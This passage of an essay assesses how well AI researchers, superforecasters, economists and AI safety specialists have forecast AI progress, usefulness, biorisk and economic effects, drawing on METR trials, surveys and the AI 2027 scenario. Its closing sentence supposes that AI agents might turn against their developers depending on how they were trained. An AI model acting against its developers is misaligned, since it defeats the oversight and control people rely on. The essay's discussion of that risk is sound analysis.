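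LEAP's researchers had a good reason for asking about a vote, because people may still disagree in 2030 about how rapid progress has been. But correcting the report couldn't show which question each respondent thought they were answering. At least one superforecaster said he had misread the question, and members of the public may have done so more often. Some of the gap between groups could therefore reflect how carefully they read it. Asking separately for the chance of rapid progress and for the panel's likely vote would have avoided much of the problem.

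### Designing a better test

The organisers of a good test of AI researchers against superforecasters would write a plan before anyone made a forecast. In it, they would define an AI researcher, fix the trend lines to use as baselines, decide how large a gap would matter and name one main comparison. Dominus's analysis shows why naming the comparison in advance is useful. Two of the 527 entries beat the market price by ordinary statistical standards, about as many as chance alone could have produced. One was the superforecasters' median, which other people had already singled out for comparison. That result therefore deserves more weight than if a search through all 527 entries had found it.

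The organisers would also recruit a third group, AI researchers with strong forecasting records, because earlier studies give some reason to expect them to do best. Everyone would answer every question in the same week, with the same pay and time limit. Participants could then revise their answers over the next few weeks, which would show whether one group benefits more from extra effort.

Superforecasters are scarce, which limits what any study can detect. LEAP's second survey had responses from 277 experts and 58 superforecasters, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations. Recruiting an unlimited number of experts would only reduce the detectable gap to about 0.37. Asking each person more questions would probably help more, because luck would have less effect on individual scores. For example, if luck on particular questions accounted for half of the variation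 between people, asking four times as many independent questions would reduce the number of people needed in each group to detect the XPT's gap from about 480 to about 300.

A group that is unusually good at foreseeing surprises could get a worse Brier score than one that is moderately better at routine questions. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions that are coin flips and 50 about events with a 5% chance of happening. Someone who knows only these base rates would have an average Brier score of about 0.15. Predicting every rare event perfectly would improve it to about 0.125, while doing moderately better on the coin flips alone would improve it to about 0.10. Governments may care most about the surprises, so the organisers should also report log scores and show the results for unlikely events separately.

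LEAP's team already asks both groups many of the same questions at regular intervals. It could get much closer to this design by also asking panelists to rank benchmarks by expected progress and to give the probability that several results will all happen.

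## Which kinds of expertise help with which questions about AI?

Forecasts of benchmark scores are among the easiest AI forecasts to check, but few people care about the scores themselves. A government wants to know whether AI will put people out of work, and a software company wants to know whether it will speed up its programmers. An AI researcher may be the best person to ask about next year's models and still know little about either question.

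### From capability to effect

A better AI model changes the economy only after its new abilities help people with real work, enough firms adopt it, and their use of it affects output, wages or employment. AI researchers should know most about what the models will be able to do. Usefulness depends on the details of a job, so programmers and people who run trials of programming tools should be better at judging those tools. Economists study adoption and its effects. For questions about safety, judging the effects calls for people who study the danger itself, such as biosecurity experts or AI safety specialists.

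Better knowledge of AI can't make up for a bad estimate of how firms behave. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will be able to do most accounting tasks by 2030. If it can, they give a 50% chance that it will save accountants a lot of time. If it does, they give a 40% chance that most firms will adopt it, and if firms do, a 50% chance that the number of accountants will fall by a tenth. The chance that the number will fall in this way is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 6%. If an AI researcher convinced them that the first figure should be 90%, the answer would rise only to 9%.

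Some effects of AI don't require wide adoption. Serious misuse might need only one user, unlike a productivity boom, which would need millions. AI companies also use their own models for research, so a useful model can speed up the next gain in capability without wider adoption.

### Which research idea will work?

AI researchers should have their largest advantage in predicting the results of AI research. Wen, Si and colleagues tested this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025). They collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers and asked which method had done better on a set of benchmarks. They recruited 25 language-processing researchers and assigned five of them to each of 45 pairs, always on a topic they knew. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each pair, and two-thirds had published on their topic.

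The five researchers' majority answer was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about what coin tosses would give. The sample is small, so this result is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 35% to 63%. Wen and colleagues also picked out the most accurate researcher on each topic, and together these researchers were right 60% of the time. That isn't evidence of skill, because the best of five people guessing independently about nine pairs would get about 69% right on average.

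The researchers didn't agree with one another much either. Each sided with the majority 75% of the time, but five people voting by coin toss would do so 69% of the time, because each person's own vote helps decide the majority. They seem to have had mostly different hunches rather than a shared, mistaken theory. One mistake they shared was often favouring the more mathematically complex method when it was the worse one.

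A language model did better after training. Wen and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a tool for searching the literature and trained it on 6,000 earlier pairs with known results. It got 64.4% of the same 45 pairs right, and 77% of the full set of 1,585. Without the training, it and other leading models were close to chance even when they could look up papers. So access to the literature wasn't enough, and practice with thousands of known outcomes helped a lot, as one would expect from Kahneman and Klein's account of expertise. But practice wasn't enough for an older model, GPT-3.5, which the same training raised only from 45% to 54%, perhaps because it contained less knowledge of recent research.

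*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar benefit from training on outcomes. It used results from public leaderboards and found that inexpensive trained models could match or beat frontier models at comparing research ideas.

These tests don't show how well a researcher predicts her own next experiment, when she knows the code and data and has had weeks to think. They also rely mostly on published papers, which leave out many failures. On a small set of unpublished projects, the accuracy of Wen and colleagues' system fell to 63.6%.

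The experts' poor result is compatible with their better forecasts on the XPT's AI benchmarks. A forecaster can expect scores to rise without knowing which of a hundred ideas will raise them, much as an insurer can predict the number of car accidents without knowing who will crash. So it may be worth asking AI researchers about the field's overall progress, even if their opinion of a particular new method deserves little weight.

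### Does AI speed up experienced programmers?

In early 2025, METR ran a trial that directly tested forecasts of AI's usefulness (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and the researchers randomly assigned each one to allow or forbid AI.

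Beforehand, 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts predicted the result. The economists were mostly academics and PhD students, and the machine learning experts came from frontier labs and leading universities. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the economists' average forecast implies a time of 61 minutes with AI, the machine learning experts' implies 62 and the developers' own implies 76. The measured slowdown implies 119 minutes. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain, but both groups of experts were far too optimistic.

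An expert who knew the literature would have expected AI to help, because earlier experiments had found that it sped up programmers by 21% and 56% on artificial tasks. These developers were unusual because they knew their large, complicated projects so well that AI had less to offer them. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues had told the forecasters about the projects but gave them little incentive to think hard about the details. Most forecasters could earn up to $50 for accuracy, and an error of 0.1 in the predicted ratio of times cost them only 50 cents.

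The developers knew the work best and made the smallest error, but they too expected AI to speed them up when it actually slowed them down. They could predict fairly well which tasks would take longest. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. Developers learn how long a task took when they finish it, but they never see how long the same task would have taken if they had switched between using AI and working without it. Even after the trial, they believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

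METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers this very weak evidence, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the true speedup was probably larger.

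*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* adjusts for these missing people and tasks. Using assumptions chosen to favour large benefits, it estimates a speedup of about 20%, which is still only about half of what both groups of experts had predicted for older, weaker tools.

AI programming tools have improved so much since then that we can infer little about programmers today from the original slowdown. The trial still shows that knowing AI or economics didn't keep people from overestimating how useful the tools of early 2025 were. It didn't include any superforecasters, so it can't show whether they would have done better.

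Knowing about past measurements may help more. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much AI increased the value of their work, they gave lower estimates, between 1.4 and 2 times, because some of what people do quickly with AI isn't worth much. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. METR suspects its staff remembered how wrong such estimates had been in its trial, though it accepts that they may have overcorrected. For future surveys, it recommends asking managers or productivity researchers instead of individual workers.

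### Tests and laboratories

In biology, forecasts of AI's capability can be compared well with forecasts of its usefulness because the same institute collected both. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median respondent expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments only after 2030, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

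Neither group had an obvious advantage on this question. The experts knew what the test required, and the superforecasters knew how to weigh evidence, but the answer also depended on how fast language models were improving. AI researchers might have done better, although they too have mostly underestimated progress on benchmarks.

The biologists' knowledge was more relevant to another part of the survey, which asked how the milestone would affect risk. The median expert gave a 0.3% annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people, rising to 1.5% if AI passed the virology test. AI was about to pass the test, so the second number was more relevant to governments. Conditional forecasts like this can be useful even when experts are wrong about how soon the condition will be met. But the experts might have reacted to the early result by deciding that the test mattered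 less than they had thought, in which case 1.5% would be too high.

A later trial tested whether AI could help novices in a real laboratory. One group could use the internet, and the other could use AI as well. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions by 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists of how many novices would complete three core tasks. These are the median forecasts.

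| Forecasters | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Of the 153 novices in the trial, about five succeeded without AI and about four with it. If the superforecasters' forecast of 16% had been right, about 12 people in the AI group should have succeeded. The AI group did somewhat better on four of five individual tasks (Hong 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*), so AI may have helped a little.

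The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, and their biggest mistake was overestimating how many novices would succeed without AI, which they put at 30%. People who have done a procedure hundreds of times may forget how hard it was to learn. The virologists' median forecasts with and without AI differed by 10 points and the superforecasters' by 8, so the two groups expected AI to help by a similar amount. The samples were small, and none of the differences between groups that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant. But the order of the groups stayed the same in more than three-quarters of the simulations they ran to check it.

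In 2025, forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on a virology test and overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. The programming trial also found less benefit than experts predicted, at a time when benchmark scores were rising faster than most people expected. People may be too quick to assume that a model that scores well will be useful in practice. But two trials of early and mid-2025 models are too few to establish a general pattern, and forecasters who correct for it could easily underestimate how useful the next generation of models will be.

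The trial's result had little effect on forecasters' views of the danger. Before seeing it, the median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. A quarter said 0.005% or less, and another quarter said 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again. The median had fallen to 0.2%, but 30 people hadn't changed their forecast. Most of the disagreement must have been about steps the trial didn't test, such as whether anyone would try to cause harm.

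### Adoption and economic growth

Economists have the best claim to know what happens after AI becomes useful. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Of the AI experts, 27 worked in the industry and 25 on AI policy, so almost half weren't building AI. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 2.5% of the experts invited ended up in the final sample, so those who did were probably unusually interested in the subject.

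The survey described three states that AI might reach by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that would take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Participants gave a probability for each scenario, then forecast growth, employment and other outcomes, both overall and assuming that each scenario had come true. The conditional questions separate participants' views about AI from their views about the economy.

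The groups largely agreed about AI progress. On average, economists gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress, AI experts 62% and superforecasters 55%. Their median forecasts of annual US economic growth were also close for the 2020s but differed more for the 2040s.

| Period and assumption | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029, all things considered | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
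| 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 2045–2049, all things considered | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| 2045–2049, rapid AI progress | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% |

Economists who expected little effect pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations and shortages of energy and chips. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, reports that the people with the highest growth forecasts thought scientific breakthroughs made by AI would outweigh all of this. Economists know the history much better than AI experts do, but that history is a good guide only if AI spreads and works like earlier technologies. AI experts may be better placed to judge whether it will.

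The groups split differently on adoption. In 2024, people used generative AI in an estimated 3.35% of US work hours. The median economist expected 10% by 2030, or 24% if AI progressed rapidly. Assuming rapid progress, economists expected 62% by 2050 and AI experts 60%, but superforecasters expected 33%. The superforecasters may be right to be cautious, or this may be another case of underestimating AI. Forecasters have already underestimated AI companies' revenue, which is some evidence for faster adoption.

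Hardly any of these forecasts have resolved. The main questions are about 2030 and 2050, so nobody can yet say whether the economists' training made them more accurate. Participants also estimated the chance that the US would adopt each of six policies, such as a retraining programme, by the end of 2026. Those outcomes will be known soon, but predicting them depends more on knowledge of American politics than on knowledge of AI's economic effects.

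### Do economists disagree about AI or about the economy?

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham compares published growth forecasts and attributes their disagreement mainly to different expectations about the pace of AI progress, not to economic questions such as how quickly firms adopt new tools. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from their survey. If Cunningham is right, AI researchers could settle much of the argument.

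Their result can be seen in the economists' answers for 2025–2029. On average, the economists gave the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios probabilities of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14%, and their median growth forecasts for those scenarios were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%. Weighting the forecasts by the probabilities gives 2.5%, the same as their overall median. Someone who is certain of rapid progress but agrees with the economists about everything else should forecast 3.3%, only 0.8 points more. So even people who disagree strongly about AI will give similar growth forecasts if they share the economists' view of its effects.

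Karger and colleagues made the argument precise by dividing up the variance of the economists' forecasts. They fitted a probability distribution to each economist's answers and pooled the distributions. They also merged the slow and moderate scenarios, leaving two. If *Y* is growth and *S* is the scenario, the law of total variance says that

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *S*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *S*]).

The term E[Var(*Y* | *S*)] is the average spread of growth within a scenario, and Var(E[*Y* | *S*]) is the spread between the scenarios' average growth rates. Both terms split again according to the forecaster, *F*:

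E[Var(*Y* | *S*)] = E[Var(*Y* | *S*, *F*)] + E[Var(E[*Y* | *S*, *F*] | *S*)]

Var(E[*Y* | *S*]) = Δ² × E[*p*(1 − *p*)] + Δ² × Var(*p*)

Here *p* is a forecaster's probability of rapid progress, and Δ is the difference in average growth between the two scenarios. The table lists the four parts in the order of the formulas, with each part's share of the variance in growth forecasts for 2030.

| What the part measures | Share |
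|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth in a given scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about the chance of rapid progress | 0.3% |

Most of the variance came from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement between economists accounted for only 16.4% of it, almost all of it about growth in a given scenario. The pattern was the same for employment, household income and wealth inequality. For the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, disagreement within scenarios made up 39.7% of the variance, and disagreement about the chance of rapid progress made up 0.2%.

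The 16.1% also includes disagreement about things other than AI's effects, though. If two economists agreed about everything to do with AI, but one expected less immigration and therefore half a point less growth in every scenario, their whole disagreement would count towards the 16.1%. Disagreements like this probably contributed, since a quarter of the economists expected growth of 1.5% or less in the slow scenario and another quarter expected at least 2.2%.

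The method also gives disagreement about effects more weight than disagreement about progress. Suppose Anna gives rapid progress a 10% chance and Ben gives it 30%, and both expect 4% growth if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Their overall forecasts are 2.2% and 2.6%, and their disagreement adds 2² × 0.01 = 0.04 to the variance. Now suppose both give rapid progress a 20% chance and expect 2% growth if it doesn't happen, but Anna expects 3% if it does and Ben expects 5%. Their overall forecasts are again 2.2% and 2.6%, but their disagreement adds 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, five times as much.

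Correcting for this exaggeration wouldn't reverse the result. The exaggeration is largest, about sevenfold, for disagreement about the rapid scenario, which the economists gave a 14% chance. Even if all of the 16.1% came from that scenario, the correction would leave about 2.3%, still far more than 0.3%. Merging two of the scenarios also hides some disagreement about AI, because a quarter of economists gave slow progress at least a 60% chance and another quarter gave it less than 17%. But growth differs by only 0.6 points between the slow and moderate scenarios, so merging probably explains no more than one or two points of the 16.1%.

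Cunningham could still be right about the published debate. Karger and colleagues cite estimates that range from less than 0.04 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year in the long run to economic growth of around 30%. The people who made these estimates may well have had very different AI systems in mind. Karger and colleagues accept that their sample may have missed those who expect the fastest progress. They also acknowledge that when two people assume "rapid" progress, one may picture AI that only just meets that description and the other AI that goes far beyond it. Some disagreement about capability would then look like disagreement about economics.

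In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical work, yet the median economist still expected economic growth of only 3.5% in the 2040s. Anyone who expects 30% growth from similar systems disagrees with typical economists about how AI would affect the economy. Better forecasts of AI would do little to resolve that disagreement. They would matter more in a disagreement with someone who expects AI to advance far beyond the rapid scenario.

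For each kind of question, the table gives the people whose knowledge seems most relevant and how well resolved forecasts support relying on them.

| Question | Most relevant knowledge | Evidence from resolved forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Which research idea will work? | Researchers on that topic, especially with practice at checking their predictions | Weak and unfavourable: experts did no better than chance on 45 pairs |
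| How high will benchmark scores go? | AI researchers | Weak to moderate: they beat superforecasters on a few related questions, but both forecast too little progress |
| Will AI help people do a task? | People who know the work, and those who run trials | Weak: in two trials every group expected too much, and superforecasters came closest in the one they joined |
| How many people and firms will use it? | Economists and managers | Very weak: most long-run forecasts are unresolved |
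| What will capable AI do to the economy? | Economists, with AI experts on how AI differs from earlier technologies | None yet: the main forecasts are for 2030 and 2050 |
| How much will it raise the risk of a disaster? | Specialists in that danger | None: the forecasts are about rare events and are very hard to score |

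## How accurate have AI safety specialists been?

Nobody can yet score forecasts of an AI catastrophe, but many of the safety specialists who warn of one have also forecast benchmark scores, company revenues and the pace of AI research. The forecasts that have resolved were fairly accurate on technical progress and less accurate on how society would react, though the specialists did much of the grading themselves.

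### A survey of forecasts for 2025

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports a survey in which AI Digest, an online publication about AI, asked its readers what would happen in 2025. It received 421 responses between 30 November and 20 January. Of the respondents, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. The respondents mostly shared the expectations of AI safety specialists, but few can have been senior specialists themselves.

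| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; 1 matches a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
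| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, forecasts made before the announcement were typically much too low and those made after it were somewhat too high. The overall median fell between them.

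Some respondents went wrong on Cybench because they expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores, which might attract scrutiny. Others went wrong by not extending the existing trend.

Respondents were furthest off on revenue, which they underestimated even though they expected faster AI progress than almost anyone. AI Digest had given them an outdated starting figure, as the three companies' annualized revenue at the end of 2024 was actually about $6.4 billion. But applying the same 3.4-fold growth to that figure would still have given a forecast of only about $22 billion.

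The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. Three of these questions resolved, all "yes". The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% every time.

More than a third of respondents gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. About 87% of the ranges for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified contained it, compared with 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. As a group, these respondents therefore judged their uncertainty about benchmarks reasonably well but were overconfident about revenue.

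Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Epoch AI didn't compare accuracy by years of experience in AI, which would have been a more direct test of expertise. It did name two well-known forecasters, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who came 3rd and 14th, but they were picked out after the results were in, so their ranks are weak evidence that experience helped. The survey also had no comparison group of superforecasters.

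### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo has made some of the most detailed forecasts of anyone in AI safety. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story of how AI might develop from 2022 to 2026. He later worked at OpenAI, then left and founded the AI Futures Project, which published a second scenario, "AI 2027", in April 2025.

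In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, Jonny Spicer (2025), an outside reader, picked out 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 correct, 9 partly correct or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. The share he judged correct fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of sixteen for 2024, as one would expect when each year of a story builds on the last. Technical predictions did better than social ones. For example, Kokotajlo predicted that the largest training run by 2024 would take about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and a commenter pointed to one that year of about 3 × 10²⁵. But Kokotajlo also expected the AI chip shortage to ease in 2024, and it didn't.

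Spicer spent about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition, so the grades are one reader's impression. They are also not entirely independent, because he changed several after showing them to Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo.

Kokotajlo reviewed the essay himself in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had foreseen that developers would turn from making models bigger to having them work longer before answering, and that AI assistants would take off around 2026, though he thought he had been somewhat lucky to get the exact years right. He had also predicted that a flood of AI propaganda would split Americans into groups with separate technology, which he accepts he got basically wrong.

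"AI 2027" is a better test in one respect, because Kokotajlo already had a reputation when he wrote it, so people didn't pick it out afterwards for being right. Its authors did the main grading. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. It averages by category because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power. Averaging the individual predictions would have given a more flattering 75% or 84%.

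In the scenario, the best SWE-bench Verified score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual score rose to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. The race between companies was closer than predicted, with leads of up to two months instead of three to nine.

A reviewer for the blog Second Thoughts objected that the most important miss was hidden in the 65% figure: how much AI speeds up AI research. By the project's own grading, progress on this measure was only 17% of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the number was low mainly because they had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's starting point. That explains the low number, but overestimating the initial speed-up is also a forecasting error, and it makes every later date too early.

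By August 2026 the project estimated a pace of 70–90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). However, the update left out the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor one for SWE-bench Verified, and some older predictions about computing power. The rise from 65% therefore doesn't show by itself that AI progress caught up with the scenario. The update also named clear failures, including a prediction about public attention to AI and one that China would merge its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026.

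Forecasters sometimes grade themselves more harshly than others do. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an informal review by a forum reader, put progress in September 2025 only about a month behind the scenario. The scenario's own authors gave a less favourable assessment a few months later. But people with opposite views can each give themselves high marks. Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about current AI methods, counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct (*Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*). He and Kokotajlo made predictions about different things, and each decided for himself what counted as a success.

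### Cotra's yearly forecasts

The record of Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk and now works at METR, is easier to check because she states numbers before each year begins or soon after. For 2025 she answered AI Digest's survey, and AI Digest determined the outcomes. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reported that she had overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath. She had also expected revenue of about $17 billion, little more than half the actual figure. She still finished third, which suggests that the other respondents also found the questions hard.

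Her forecasts for 2026 have erred in the other direction. In January, when METR's longest measured time horizon was just under five hours, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Both figures are for 50% success, while LEAP asked about 80%. By early March she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative, according to a later post on Planned Obsolescence (2026).

She also listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by December, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. In August she reviewed them with help from two AI models in Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks, playing Pokémon about as well as a ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. She thought it could probably make a simple visual novel and was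 on course to make a coherent four-minute video. Among the harder tasks, she thought AI had met the one about publishable mathematics in spirit, although it might not have been able to write the paper well enough.

She concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. If the year ends as she expected in August, AI will have managed four of the easier tasks and arguably one of the harder ones, which is what her probabilities implied. That total is consistent with faster progress because some of the successes came months before the deadline. Ten tasks are too few to judge her calibration with much confidence, and several were vague enough that a stricter grader could score her differently.

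### The November 2026 update

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts sharply earlier. All of the update's authors now think an AI that could replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029.

Lifland and colleagues named METR's report on Anthropic, described earlier, as the biggest single reason for their update. METR had estimated that the pace of progress there had doubled, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the doubling. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had made progress about 1.7 times as fast (roughly 2 to the power of 0.8). Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied a less than 4% chance of a speed-up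 this large by November.

A surprise like that should change someone's mind, but the estimate is uncertain. By the same arithmetic, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall pace implies a speed-up due to AI of about 1.2 to 2.4. If the speed-up were only 1.2, the case for a large revision would be much weaker.

One of the project's new dates, February 2027, comes from keeping only those runs of its old model that match METR's estimate. That date therefore relies on the most extreme runs of a model that had just failed, and the forecasters couldn't reach strong conclusions about why. Their simpler methods, which extend various recent trends, avoid this problem and gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, so the case for an early date doesn't depend on the old model alone.

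Another specialist, Cotra (2026), read the report similarly. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she thought Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. But she hadn't seen the unredacted report either, and Kokotajlo and Lifland had commented on her draft, so her agreement adds little independent evidence.

### Learning or overreacting?

The AI Futures Project has published its members' earlier forecasts, so it is unusually easy to see how often they have changed their minds. The table gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecasts made up to January 2026 come from the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which inferred some of the oldest from related forecasts. The last row applies the shift of about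 1.5 years reported in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

In November the authors gave such AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, so both men's dates have moved earlier again.

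The direction of a good forecaster's next revision should be hard to predict, because anyone who expects to move a date earlier should do so at once. Lifland's recorded median moved earlier five times in a row after his 2021 forecast, counting one revision in 2022 and two in 2024 that the table leaves out. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction about 6% of the time. He probably reacted too slowly to the first signs of rapid progress, as most forecasters did.

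Since early 2025 the dates have moved later and then earlier again, which makes a fixed bias towards short timelines less likely. But there is also a limit to how much a well-calibrated forecaster should change their mind. If they give an event a probability *p* and update correctly until it resolves, the squares of all their changes should add up, on average, to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 if they start from 50%. Going from 50% to 25% and back adds up to half of that (0.0625 + 0.0625) and leaves the forecaster where they started. One swing of this size is quite compatible with good calibration, but several would suggest overreaction.

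The reasons for each revision are more informative than its direction. In April 2026 the project was learning from evidence, citing new measurements that showed AI's ability to complete long software tasks doubling about every four months, faster than it had assumed. In July 2025 Lifland moved his forecast date later by two years, partly because of evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down, but also because he and his colleagues had corrected their model. He attributed an earlier change, in mid-2024, at least partly to spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. Correcting a model and meeting different people can both improve a forecast, but neither is new evidence about AI.

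Many others changed their forecasts in the same direction at the same time. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, describes how timelines across the field shortened after the first reasoning models, then lengthened in the second half of 2025 to beyond where they had started. The November forecast can be checked fairly soon, since 2027 is almost here, but if there is a deliberate slowdown, nobody will be able to score it clearly as right or wrong.

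### Does a good record on progress earn trust about catastrophe?

Most warnings of an AI catastrophe start from the claim that AI will soon become extremely capable. Many people dismissed the warnings because they found this claim absurd, but AI progress over the last five years has weakened that objection. Someone who took Kokotajlo's essay seriously in 2021 would probably have been better prepared for 2026 than someone who trusted the forecasters who expected slow progress on MATH. It seems reasonable to give more weight to his forecasts of how capable AI will be in two or three years.

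Selection weakens this argument. People still talk about the 2021 essay because it turned out well, and if 30 people had each written such a story, the best one would look impressive even if all 30 were guessing. Kokotajlo told Collier that some people at OpenAI and Anthropic had expected AGI by now. Specialists also disagree enough that some will look right whatever happens. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave this about a 6% chance. "AI 2027" partly avoids the selection problem, since it was a new forecast by someone already known for an earlier one. Progress has been slower than in the scenario but in broadly the same direction, which suggests skill, and perhaps some luck in the 2021 essay.

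A forecaster's reasoning also matters, even when the forecast is correct. Kokotajlo correctly expected capable AI agents by 2025, but he thought developers would get there by training language models to play games such as Diplomacy. They actually trained them on mathematics, coding and web research. This difference has little effect on a forecast of what agents can do, but it could greatly affect a forecast of whether they will turn against their developers, because a model's goals may depend on how people trained it.

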